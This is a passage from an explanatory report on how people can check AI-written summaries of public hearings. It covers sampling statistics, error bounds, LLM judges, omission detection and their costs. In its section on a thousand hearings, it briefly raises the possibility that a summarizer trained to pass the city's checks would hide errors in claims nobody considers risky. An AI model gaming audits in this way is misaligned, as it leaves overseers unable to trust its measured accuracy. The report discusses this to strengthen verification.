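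All of these studies used text. A brief search found no controlled experiment in which people checked a summary against an hour or more of audio or video, with and without links. In the closest work, Xu, Li and colleagues tested a system at Ciena on five company videos averaging 55 minutes and five lectures averaging 73 minutes. The system answered 94% of questions about the company videos correctly, compared with 31% for an earlier system. Three Ciena engineers who tried it said it helped them find information and trace answers to particular segments. But the researchers had no comparison group, and their accuracy figures don't measure how well the engineers could spot wrong answers.

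The Ciena system can also produce many links for a single answer. In the tests it retrieved 200 pieces of evidence for each question, out of about 680 in an average company video, and it is designed to return them with their times. An engineer who checked an answer against all of them would have to go through nearly 30% of the evidence from the meeting.

### How accurate links need to be

A wrong link wastes time. Suppose clicking takes five seconds. If the link is wrong, the reporter watches for a minute before she realizes it, then spends four minutes finding the passage herself. With the earlier assumptions about viewing, judging, wages and errors, the results depend heavily on how many links are right.

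| Links that open the right passage | Time per claim | Time for 20 claims | Potential loss that justifies a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 5.5 min | 110 min | $69 |
| 34% | 4.9 min | 97 min | $61 |
| 81% | 2.5 min | 51 min | $32 |
| 100% | 1.6 min | 32 min | $20 |

The 34% is the share of topics that Yılbırt and colleagues' best system placed within 30 seconds, and the 81% is the share of fully correct links in the medical notes. Neither comes from a summary of a hearing. Under these assumptions, links save time if at least 22% of them are right. For claims that the reporter could find in 15 seconds by searching for a rare word, however, at least 87% have to be right. Links are therefore most useful for the claims that are hardest to find, but software probably also links those claims to the wrong place most often.

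Even with perfect links, checking isn't worthwhile for the curious resident, who has only $2 at stake. For them, a link can only affect how believable the claim looks. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could lead people to overestimate how well the source supports a claim. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations made people trust AI answers more, but also an experiment in which access to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

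There is fairly good evidence that, for short texts, links help people who use them. Unopened links could plausibly make false claims more convincing, but neither *Traceable Text* nor *PaperTrail* tested this directly. This risk could matter a lot in practice, since most participants in Møller and colleagues' experiment who asked the assistant first never opened the available video. A newspaper could log which links its reporters open before a story runs, so that an editor would know which claims nobody had checked this way. However, a click does not prove that the reporter listened to the whole passage.

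## Spot checks and how many claims to sample

If checking every claim takes too long, a reviewer can spot-check a sample. A small random sample can give a city a useful estimate of how often its summarizer is wrong across hundreds of hearings, but it is a poor way for an editor to find the errors in one summary before a story runs.

### Five claims out of 20

Suppose one of the 20 claims in the hearing summary is wrong and the reporter checks five at random. Even if she recognizes every wrong claim she checks, she has a 25% chance of finding it. If she recognizes only 70% of the wrong claims she checks (a reviewer sensitivity of 70%), her chance falls to 17.5%. If two claims are wrong, a perfect reviewer has a 45% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, even a perfect reviewer would have to check 19 of the 20 claims to have a 95% chance of finding it.

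She also learns little about the other 15 claims if her five are correct. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among the 15 is 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵), whatever she found in the five.

### How many checks it takes to find an error

Now suppose the city draws claims at random from many summaries. With an error rate *p* and reviewer sensitivity *s*, a single check finds nothing with probability 1 − *ps*, and *n* independent checks all find nothing with probability (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is

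1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

If 5% of claims are wrong and the reviewer recognizes every wrong claim, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the reviewer recognizes only 70% of wrong claims, the same 59 checks give an 88% chance, and reaching 95% takes 85 checks.

| Error rate | Checks for a 95% chance, *s* = 1 | Checks for a 95% chance, *s* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 20 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
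| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 855 |

The city can measure *s* by slipping claims it knows are false into the reviewer's sample and counting how many the reviewer catches. This overestimates *s* if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

### What a clean sample shows

If a reviewer checks *n* claims and finds no errors, the error rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the error rate *p* at which a sample of *n* claims would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. For larger samples this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" for samples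 of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

After checking 59 claims and finding no errors, the city can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. If its reviewer recognizes only 70% of errors, the limit rises to about 7%. This comes from the formula 3/(*ns*), where *n* is the number of claims checked and *s* is the share of errors the reviewer recognizes. The reporter checked only five claims and found no errors, so the exact limit at the same confidence level is 45%.

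A sample with no errors is much less informative about rare errors than about common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests that try to provoke harmful behavior from AI models. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, the tester learns very little about whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, because that result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. But Kaur also argues against dismissing such tests, since 520 clean trials are strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%.

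In the earlier example, a city relies on 100,000 claims a year, and five lead to legal disputes. By the rule of three, the city would need to check 60,000 claims and find none that would lead to a dispute to show that the rate is no higher than five in 100,000. It can learn how often its summaries are wrong from a few hundred checks, but it has to guard against the most expensive errors another way, such as by checking every claim about a vote or a contract.

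### Claims from the same hearing

The formulas above assume independent checks, but claims from one summary are often wrong together, perhaps because a microphone was faulty, the speech recognition confused two commissioners all evening, or half the evidence was on slides. If a reviewer checks all 20 claims from each of three hearings, the 60 checks cover only three microphones and three sets of speakers, so they provide less information than 60 independent checks would.

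Survey statisticians correct for this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated measurements of the same model. If a reviewer checks *m* claims per hearing and the errors within a hearing have correlation *ρ*, then *n* checks are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 60 checks from three hearings are worth 21. With a correlation of 0.3 they are worth nine.

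Taking one claim from each hearing avoids the problem, but the reviewer then has to open a new recording and read a new summary for every claim. Suppose this setup takes three minutes. At the earlier rates for claims that are easy and hard to find, the check itself takes an average of 2.7 minutes. In ten hours, the reviewer can check 105 claims at one per hearing, 174 at four per hearing or 210 at 20 per hearing. If the correlation is 0.1, these are equivalent to 105, 134 and 73 independent checks, so four per hearing is the best of the three.

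The city can estimate the correlation from its own results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the margin of error that treats a group of test items as a single observation if they are always right or wrong together, and as separate observations if they are unrelated. The formula needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, below which the calculated margins tend to be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating margins on simulated grouped questions, and only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups was reliable at every sample size. For the city, 200 claims from 50 hearings are therefore better than 200 from ten.

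### Checking risky claims more often

Claims that are more likely to be wrong, or would do more harm if they were, are good candidates for extra checking. These include numbers, names, attributions, decisions, and claims whose wording is far from anything in the transcript. In the YouTube audit, such wording was associated with unsupported claims.

Suppose four of the 20 claims in a typical summary are risky in this sense and have a 15% chance of being wrong, while the other 16 have a 2.5% chance. The summary then contains one error on average, with 0.6 expected among the risky claims and 0.4 among the rest. A reviewer who checks only the four risky claims, and catches every error in them, finds 60% of the errors on average with a fifth of the work of checking all 20. The same reviewer would find 20% by checking four claims at random.

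Errors found by checking difficult or flagged cases give a misleading picture of the whole. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) audits an automatic scorer of chatbot conversations against a language model's verdicts. In one test condition, the language model's verdicts matched the scorer's positive verdicts 67% of the time on 81 difficult cases, but in 23 of 24 cases (96%) in a representative sample. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports results for software-flagged records separately from those for a random sample, because pooling them would overstate the error rate.

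Another solution is to weight each check by the inverse of its selection probability. Suppose the city has 1,000 hearings with 20,000 claims, of which 4,000 are risky. Its reviewer checks 200 of the risky claims, or one in 20, and 200 of the other 16,000, or one in 80. At the rates above, the reviewer should find about 30 errors among the risky claims and five among the rest. The raw error rate is 35/400, or 8.75%. But with weighting, each error in a risky claim counts 20 times and each of the others counts 80 times, so the estimated total is 30 × 20 + 5 × 80 = 1,000 errors, or 5% of all claims.

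The weights make the estimate unbiased because they offset each claim's chance of selection. A wrong claim with a 1-in-80 chance of being sampled adds 80 to the estimated total when it is sampled, so on average it adds one. This works only if every claim has some chance of selection. If the reviewer never checked any of the 16,000 ordinary claims, the estimate would miss their 400 errors, whatever the weights.

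In this example, the reviewer finds 35 errors with risk-weighted sampling, compared with 20 in a simple random sample of 400. The margin of error on the overall error rate falls only from 2.1 to 2.0 percentage points, so risk-weighted sampling is mainly useful here for finding more errors to correct and learn from.

The gains in precision can be larger when software predicts well which items are uncertain. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, set each item's chance of selection in proportion to a model's uncertainty about it. In their tests on survey, census and protein data, this sometimes reduced the number of human labels needed by 80% or more compared with standard methods. But very small selection probabilities are risky, because an error found in a claim that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*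 (2025) shows a case in which extreme probabilities made the estimates unstable. The city can prevent this by giving every claim a reasonable minimum chance of selection.

An auditor can also learn where the errors are during an audit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested this on an AI system that extracts 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditing software started without these figures but came to sample the weak categories most.

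### When to stop checking

Factories have long used sampling to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. The buyer inspects a fixed number of items and accepts the batch if it finds no more than an agreed number of defects. Suppose the city wants at least a 95% chance of rejecting a summarizer with a 5% error rate. All four plans below achieve this if the reviewer makes no mistakes and the checks are independent, but they differ in how often they pass a good summarizer.

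| Claims to check | Errors allowed | Chance that a summarizer with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

The plan that allows no errors takes the least work but would reject a good summarizer almost half the time. Lawyers have met the same problem in e-discovery, where software helps them search huge collections for documents they must hand over to the other side. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm says that tests that allow no errors take far less review than estimating the result directly, but are likely to fail adequate searches. Dimm proposes testing in stages instead, so that the amount of review depends on how good the search was.

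A reviewer can also decide after each claim whether to continue. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) traces this approach to the statistician Abraham Wald's work on quality control. In Wald's test, the city divides the likelihood of its results at an error rate of 5% by their likelihood at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. A correct claim multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and a wrong claim multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The city rejects the summarizer when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the summarizer at roughly 5% each.

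With these numbers, the reviewer accepts the summarizer after 72 correct claims in a row. One error raises the requirement to 111 correct claims. The reviewer rejects the summarizer after two errors among the first eight claims or three among the first 48. On average, the test takes a little over 100 checks for a summarizer with a 1% error rate and fewer for one at 5%, compared with 181 for the fixed plan with similar protection. The reviewer has to check claims in random order, because a test that starts with the easy ones may end before reaching the errors.

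The city can't get the same benefit by calculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each check and stopping when it likes the result, because each extra look is another chance to be misled by a lucky run. "Anytime-valid" intervals allow for this by being wider. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine such intervals with machine verdicts and extra checks where the human verdict is hard to predict. On a set of chatbot comparisons, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best earlier method. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 385 labels if the reviewer fixes the sample size in advance, so being free to stop at any time can more than double the number of labels needed.

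### Combining machine verdicts with human ones

A language model can check all 20,000 claims cheaply, but its error count may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of human verdicts to correct a large set of machine ones. Let *Y* be 1 if a person finds a claim wrong and 0 otherwise, and let *f* be the machine's verdict on the same scale. The estimated error rate is

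mean of *f* over the unchecked claims + mean of (*Y* − *f*) over the checked claims.

The second term measures how far the machine's count is off. The estimate is unbiased as long as the checked claims are a random sample, however inaccurate the machine is.

Suppose a reviewer checks 400 random claims and finds 20 wrong, or 5%. The machine flagged 32 of the 400 as wrong, or 8%, including 16 of the 20 that were actually wrong. It also flagged 8.5% of the other 19,600 claims. The machine's rate on the checked claims was 3 percentage points too high, so subtracting 3 points from 8.5% gives an estimated error rate of 5.5%.

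In this case the machine did not actually help. The 95% margin is 2.2 points, slightly worse than the 2.1 points from the 400 human checks alone, because the machine's 16 false alarms and four misses add as much noise as its correct flags remove. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the machine a weight λ between ignoring it (0) and using it fully (1):

mean of *Y* over the checked claims + λ × (mean of *f* over the unchecked claims − mean of *f* over the checked claims).

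With the best weight, about 0.48, the estimate becomes 5% + 0.48 × 0.5%, or 5.2%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The city would need about 630 human checks to get the same margin without the machine.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the share of human checks saved is roughly the squared correlation between the machine's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, the saving is about 37%. It would rise to 63% if the machine still caught 80% of wrong claims but falsely flagged only 1% of correct ones instead of 4%. When most claims are correct, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, so reducing them can matter more than catching a few more errors.

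Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a machine judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction was usually smaller.

Skipping the human checks altogether is much riskier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared translation systems using scores from a language model. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from the model's scores alone contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Adding human scores for a small sample brought this close to 95%.

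Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction, which adjusts the overall share of claims the machine flags as wrong for how often it misses errors and raises false alarms. This correction stays unbiased when the checked claims contain a larger or smaller share of errors than the rest. But the 400 checks in the example include only 20 wrong claims, 16 of which the machine caught, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Corrected estimates can become unstable when the human-checked set is this small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

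All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct. If the reviewer catches only 70% of wrong claims and never rejects a correct one, the 5.2% in the example corresponds to a true rate of about 7.5%.

### Random minutes for finding omissions

To estimate how much a summary omits, a reviewer has to sample the recording instead of the claims. Lawyers use a similar method, called an "elusion test", in which they read a random sample of the documents that a search set aside as irrelevant. The law firm Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which a court found this test reasonable. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, written for e-discovery specialists, reviewers find five relevant documents among 383 sampled from 100,000 unread ones. They can then expect between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents in the whole unread set.

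For recordings, the reviewer picks random minutes, plays each with enough context to understand it, and lists everything a good summary should mention. The reviewer then opens the summary and looks for those points. Someone who reads the summary first may judge what matters by what it includes. A ten-minute argument is more likely to overlap a random minute than a one-sentence disclosure is, so the reviewer should count a point only if it begins in the chosen minute. The method would also work for machine logs, with random blocks of lines instead of minutes.

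Suppose a reviewer plays three random minutes from each of 100 hearings and lists 30 important points, nine of which are missing from the summaries. The estimated omission rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%. Nine omissions in 300 minutes works out to 5.4 per three-hour hearing.

The minutes sampled for checking should come from the whole recording, including parts that the summary covers. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that lawyers who sample only the discarded documents can overestimate how much of the relevant material they found, because even a low rate of relevant items in a large discarded set can mean that many were missed. For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of AI benchmarks, the author reviewed 200 of the 980,323 records that the screening software had dropped at one stage and found none that belonged in the survey. By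 the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the dropped records could still have belonged. That is about 14,700 records, almost as many as the 14,767 in the final collection, so the author does not treat the result as proof that omissions were negligible.

Spot-checking random minutes of a single hearing is of little use. If the reporter plays 18 of the 180 minutes, she has a 10% chance of hearing the commissioner's disclosure about her brother's land.

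### One hour on the battery hearing

The reporter has an hour, a searchable transcript and a summary with 20 claims. She starts with the claims that could do the most damage if wrong, such as the vote, the $250,000 figure and any claim that names a person, because random sampling would waste much of the hour. If she can't find the passage for a claim within half a minute, she leaves that claim for later.

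Suppose 15 of the claims are easy to find. At 1.75 minutes each, they take 26 minutes to check. She then spends 11 minutes on the two hard claims that matter most to her story, perhaps including the lawyer's concession on working hours. She spends another 20 minutes searching the transcript for omissions, using her list of what the story needs. This leaves her about three minutes for extra rewinding.

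Three of the 20 claims remain unchecked. If one of them is that forty residents spoke against the plant, she can ask the clerk for the list of speakers or leave the number out. If exactly one of the 20 claims is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, there is an 85% chance that she has checked it. If she has an 80% chance of noticing an error in a claim she checks, the chance that she has caught it is 68%. If she had checked five claims at random, that chance would be 20%.

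### A thousand hearings

Checking all 20,000 claims from 1,000 hearings would take about 900 hours at 2.7 minutes each, and cost $27,000 at $30 an hour. To estimate the summarizer's reliability, the city can instead draw 100 hearings at random. For each hearing, the reviewer plays three random minutes and lists the important points before opening the summary to look for them. The reviewer then checks two randomly chosen risky claims and two of the others. If each random minute takes three minutes to review and opening each hearing takes another three, the total is 38 hours, which costs $1,140.

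At the error rates assumed above, the reviewer should find about 35 wrong claims. After weighting, the city would know the overall error rate to within about 2.3 percentage points, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same hearing. Adding machine verdicts on all 20,000 claims could narrow that margin. The estimate of omissions would be much rougher because it would be based on perhaps 30 important points.

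The city can also use the 35 errors to decide which claims to check. If 15 of them are wrong dollar amounts, it can have someone check every dollar amount before it publishes a summary. It should still check some claims at random, in case errors start appearing in claims that nobody considers risky. This could happen if the vendor trains the summarizer to pass the city's checks.

An update to the model can change the error rate, so the old sample may no longer apply. The city can have the new version summarize some of the old hearings and run Wald's test on one random claim from each summary. If the first 72 claims are all correct, this takes about seven hours.

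## Using a second model to check the summary

The city could also have a second model compare every claim with the transcript and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Current judges are good at checking claims against written text, less reliable on long videos, and poor at noticing omissions unless someone restructures the task.

### How the check works

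In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. They collected 7,583 answers and had a model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each one into claims that state one fact and make sense on their own. For example, "He offered $250,000" would become "the developer offered $250,000 for road repairs". The model then compared each claim with the full text of the cited web pages and labeled it as clearly supported, loosely supported, subject to conflicting sources, contradicted, or absent from the sources. It also gave a confidence score and the evidence for each label. It placed 11% of the 98,020 claims in the last three groups.

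Splitting a text into claims can leave out some of its facts. Two annotators checked 100 of the answers and found only 24 faulty claims among 1,379, but the model had also skipped 273 facts, or about one in six, and a judge never checks skipped facts. For a summary of a hearing, simple software could at least confirm that every name and number in the summary appears in one of the claims.

The judge can receive the whole source or only the passages a search program retrieves for each claim. Kim and colleagues tried both on 723 claims from their book study, 69 of which readers had marked unfaithful. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book, reached an F1 score of 58.2 out of 100 on the unfaithful claims. F1 combines the share of unfaithful claims the judge caught with the share of its flags that were right. If the two shares were equal, the judge would have missed about 42% of the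 unfaithful claims, and about 42% of its flags would have been false alarms.

These results date from early 2024 and are weak evidence about today's models. But checking some claims still takes more than a few retrieved passages. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues had readers write 1,001 pairs of true and false claims about 67 recent novels, and the largest share of the pairs required reasoning over the entire book. Checking the claim that forty residents spoke against the plant likewise requires the whole source.

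For a single hearing, there is little reason to retrieve passages instead of giving the model the whole transcript. The transcript has about 36,000 tokens, a small part of a current model's context window. At $4 per million tokens, reading it once costs 14 cents, and reading it once for each of the 20 claims costs about $2.90.

### The cost of triage

If a person checks only the claims that the judge flags, the cost per summary is

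*M* + *q* × *H*,

where *M* is the machine's cost, *q* is the share of claims it flags, and *H* is the cost of having a person check every claim. The flagged share depends on the error rate *p*, the share *d* of wrong claims that the judge detects, and the share *a* of correct claims that it flags by mistake:

*q* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *a*.

At the earlier average of 2.7 minutes per claim and $30 an hour, a person needs 54 minutes to check all 20 claims, which costs $27. Suppose the judge costs $3 per summary, 5% of claims are wrong, and the judge flags 80% of the wrong claims and 4% of the correct ones. It then flags 7.8% of all claims. If a person checks only those, the total cost per summary falls to about $5.

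The formula leaves out the cost of uncaught errors. In the earlier example, each wrong claim cost the city an average of $50. If each summary contains one wrong claim and the reviewer recognizes 80% of the wrong claims she examines, the expected loss per summary is $50 × (1 − 0.8*d*).

| Method | Wrong claims the judge catches | False alarms | Claims a person checks | Cost of checking | Cost plus expected loss |
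|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person checks everything | – | – | 100% | $27 | $37 |
| Triage | 80% | 4% | 8% | $5 | $23 |
| Triage | 80% | 30% | 33% | $12 | $30 |
| Triage | 95% | 30% | 33% | $12 | $24 |
| Triage | 40% | 4% | 6% | $5 | $39 |

The judge that catches only 40% of wrong claims has the lowest checking cost, partly because it sends fewer wrong claims to the reviewer, but it has the highest total cost in the table once losses from wrong claims are included. If a wrong claim costs more than about $137, having a person check everything is cheaper than using even the judge in the second row.

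False alarms may also make the reviewer less careful. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, about half of the flags are real errors, but at 30% only one in eight is. A reviewer who has dismissed seven flags in a row may dismiss the eighth too quickly. The formula also assumes that flagged claims take as long to check as the average claim, but they are probably harder.

Some tools use the judge's flags to guide a person who still reads everything. In *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that highlights unsupported words in a summary and links the rest to evidence. People checking summaries of news articles found 62% of the wrong words without the tool and 79% with it. In a separate test, also on news articles, the tool flagged 55% of the wrong words. Someone who checked only the flagged words would therefore probably find fewer errors than someone working without the tool.

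### Claims about text and claims about video

To test their judge, Xu and colleagues had two annotators label 100 of its verdicts, 20 from each of the five groups. The judge matched the annotators' final label on 98. Weighted by how common each label was, its accuracy was 95.6%. All 60 verdicts that a claim was unsupported were right, and in both mismatches the judge had rated the claim as better supported than the annotators did.

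This is strong evidence that the judge's flags are reliable, but weaker evidence about how many errors it missed, because only 40 of the 100 verdicts were on claims it had passed. If both of the generous verdicts were for claims that the sources did not support, then at that rate about 4,400 of the 87,204 claims the judge passed would be unsupported, in addition to the 10,816 it flagged. The judge would have caught only 71% of the unsupported claims. The sample is too small to rule this out.

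The audit also covered only text. Google's answers cited YouTube more often than any other site, but the researchers excluded it along with other social media.

Results on video vary widely, even for the same model. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) used clips that averaged about 50 seconds. For each of 2,000 questions, a judge had to accept a true statement and reject a copy with one detail changed. Gemini 3 Flash did both in 83.6% of cases, and the best of four programs built specifically to detect such errors did both in 34.6%. Random guessing would do both in 25% of cases.

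Gemini 3 Flash did much worse in *VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a test by a different team from the book study's. Five models wrote detailed descriptions of 500 videos lasting from four seconds to 90 minutes, and human annotators labeled about 64,000 sentences as correct or incorrect. Judges then had to find the incorrect sentences. Gemini 3 Flash, with access to the sound, did best. It caught 40% of them, and 55% of the sentences it flagged were actually incorrect. GPT-5 mini caught 33%, and 39% of the sentences it flagged were incorrect.

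These figures imply that Gemini 3 Flash falsely flagged roughly 18% of the correct sentences. If it did the same with the hearing summary, it would flag about 19% of the claims, and only one flag in ten would be a real error. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the incorrect sentences misdescribed actions or their order, whereas most claims about a hearing concern what people said. The judges were also not the strongest models now available. The gap between the two studies could come from video length, or from the difference between details that researchers changed on purpose and mistakes that a model made by itself.

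For *MELON* (2026), a collection of long videos with written summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash screened every summary in the test set against its video, and three people reviewed the 617 it flagged. For 98 of those, all three would have left the summary unchanged. The team also reviewed some unflagged summaries, found 97% free of errors, and concluded that Gemini caught most errors.

The 97% alone doesn't show what share of the errors the judge model caught, because it also depends on how many summaries were wrong to begin with. Suppose 5% of the claims about a hearing are wrong. If the judge model flags 10% of all claims and 3% of the rest are wrong, it has missed more than half of the errors.

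### Checking for omissions

LLM judges are much worse at detecting omissions than at detecting false claims. Fox and colleagues measured the difference in the companion paper to their census of medical notes. They built pairs of notes, one complete and one that either lacked a single fact (293 pairs) or had a single fact added or altered (202 pairs). Eight versions of a judge compared each note with its transcript. The main measure was paired discrimination, the probability that the judge scores the flawed note below the complete one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

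The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge also has no complete version of the note to compare with. Two of the judges gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a note was both accurate and complete. They flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes.

Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look up. They tried different wording, eight votes per note, and software that searched for better prompts. These changes affected how many notes the model judges flagged, but didn't make the judges much better at distinguishing incomplete notes from complete ones.

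Their remedy replaces the open question with many small ones. Without seeing the note, one model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. Another pass removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious omitting each remaining fact would be. A judge then looks for each fact in the note, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes, at 45 cents per note.

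A cheaper version has one model list the facts and check them in a single call, with more room to reason. It costs about five cents and caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with 6.2% false alarms. But it returns only a score, while the longer procedure identifies the missing fact.

The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement in paired discrimination, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. Averaging those verdicts makes them much less useful, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission.

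Both methods almost always failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The longer method caught none of 57 such cases, and the single call caught four. The longer method is also relatively poor at detecting invented content, so it needs to be used with an ordinary judge.

Fox and colleagues then tried the methods on 261 real notes from their census.

| Method | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
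|---|---|---|
| Separate verdict on each fact | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single call, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |

Both methods raised many more false alarms on the real notes than on the constructed ones. Some of these may have been real omissions, because the strict reviewers in the census had rejected most reports of missing facts. After the researchers chose a new threshold using the real notes, the single call caught slightly more omissions than the ordinary judge, with about half the false alarms, but it still missed two thirds of the verified omissions.

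The check helps the reporter most by identifying the missing fact. In 34 of the 45 cases where the longer method flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified that omission. If the check flagged a commissioner's missing statement about her brother's land and linked to that moment in the recording, the reporter could verify the omission in perhaps two minutes.

The method may not work as well for hearings as for medical notes. A good medical note contains nearly all of the important facts, while a good summary of a hearing leaves out most statements, so the result would depend heavily on how the model grades the importance of the missing facts. The newspaper would have to tell the model that conflicts of interest are critical.

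Models seem able to judge whether a summary covers a given point. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) had a model and three people score coverage sentence by sentence for 240 items. The model's scores correlated at 0.71 with the average human score, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 between pairs of people. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's scores.

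### When people check against summarized evidence

A model can also shorten the evidence and leave the verdict to a person. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 online workers in the US. They rated political statements on a six-level scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Half the workers could open full web pages as evidence, and the other half saw AI-written summaries of the same pages.

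Both groups matched the professional fact-checkers' rating 31% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. Completing 600 ratings took 23.67 hours with full pages (142 seconds each) and 20.50 hours with summaries (123 seconds each), so workers could complete about 15% more ratings in the same time with summaries. The paper's conclusion puts the gain at nearly double, which its results do not support.

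The saving was probably small because most workers read little in either case. About 85% in each group never went beyond the first link. The task also differs from checking a summary, since the workers were judging whether statements were true.

Workers who saw summaries agreed with each other more, although they were no more accurate. Roitero and colleagues suggest that shorter evidence leaves less room for different interpretations. The risk is that a detail missing from the summary is missing for everyone who relies on it. Suppose five people check whether the lawyer accepted limits on working hours by reading the same model-written summary of the discussion. If the summary omits that he accepted the limits only on weekends, all five may approve an overstated claim, and their agreement would look like strong confirmation even though it rests on one unchecked summary.

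### Errors the judge shares with the summarizer

A judge that reads the same transcript as the summarizer will miss transcription errors, just as the reporter would. If a third of the wrong claims come from transcription errors and the judge catches 80% of the others, it catches only 53% of all wrong claims. The city could give the judge the audio, or it could give the judge a second transcript from a different speech recognition system and flag every name or number on which the two transcripts differ. A bad microphone may still cause both systems to make the same mistake.

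Models can also share weaknesses. If two judges each miss 20% of wrong claims, together they miss only 4% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they miss the same claims. *VidOmni-Bench* found that models were unreliable when they judged sentences they had written themselves, which is a good reason to use a judge from a different company than the summarizer.

Using a model from a different family doesn't remove every shared weakness. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight tests with a Gemini model in place of a GPT model. Paired discrimination was about 0.95 for added or altered facts, but still only 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. In one of the two tests, however, the Gemini model flagged about a fifth of the notes with an omission and fewer than 4% of the complete ones, which none of the eight GPT judges had managed.

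### Why the judge needs human labels

A small change in instructions can make a second model useless as a checker. In the system described in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), one model describes a video frame without seeing the claim, so it cannot simply agree with the claim. A small language model then compares the claim with the description. It rejected all 40 test claims when given strict instructions, including one that mentioned a squirrel where the description had "squirrel character", and none when told to tolerate paraphrase. Larger models are less sensitive to instructions, but the census of medical notes also found that instructions had large effects.

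*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with a strict rule-based program for checking numbers in AI-written research papers. The judge confirmed more of the correct numbers than the program did, but it also accepted about three times as many numbers that belonged to a different experiment. The hearing chair's remark about last month's gas station vote could mislead an LLM judge in the same way.

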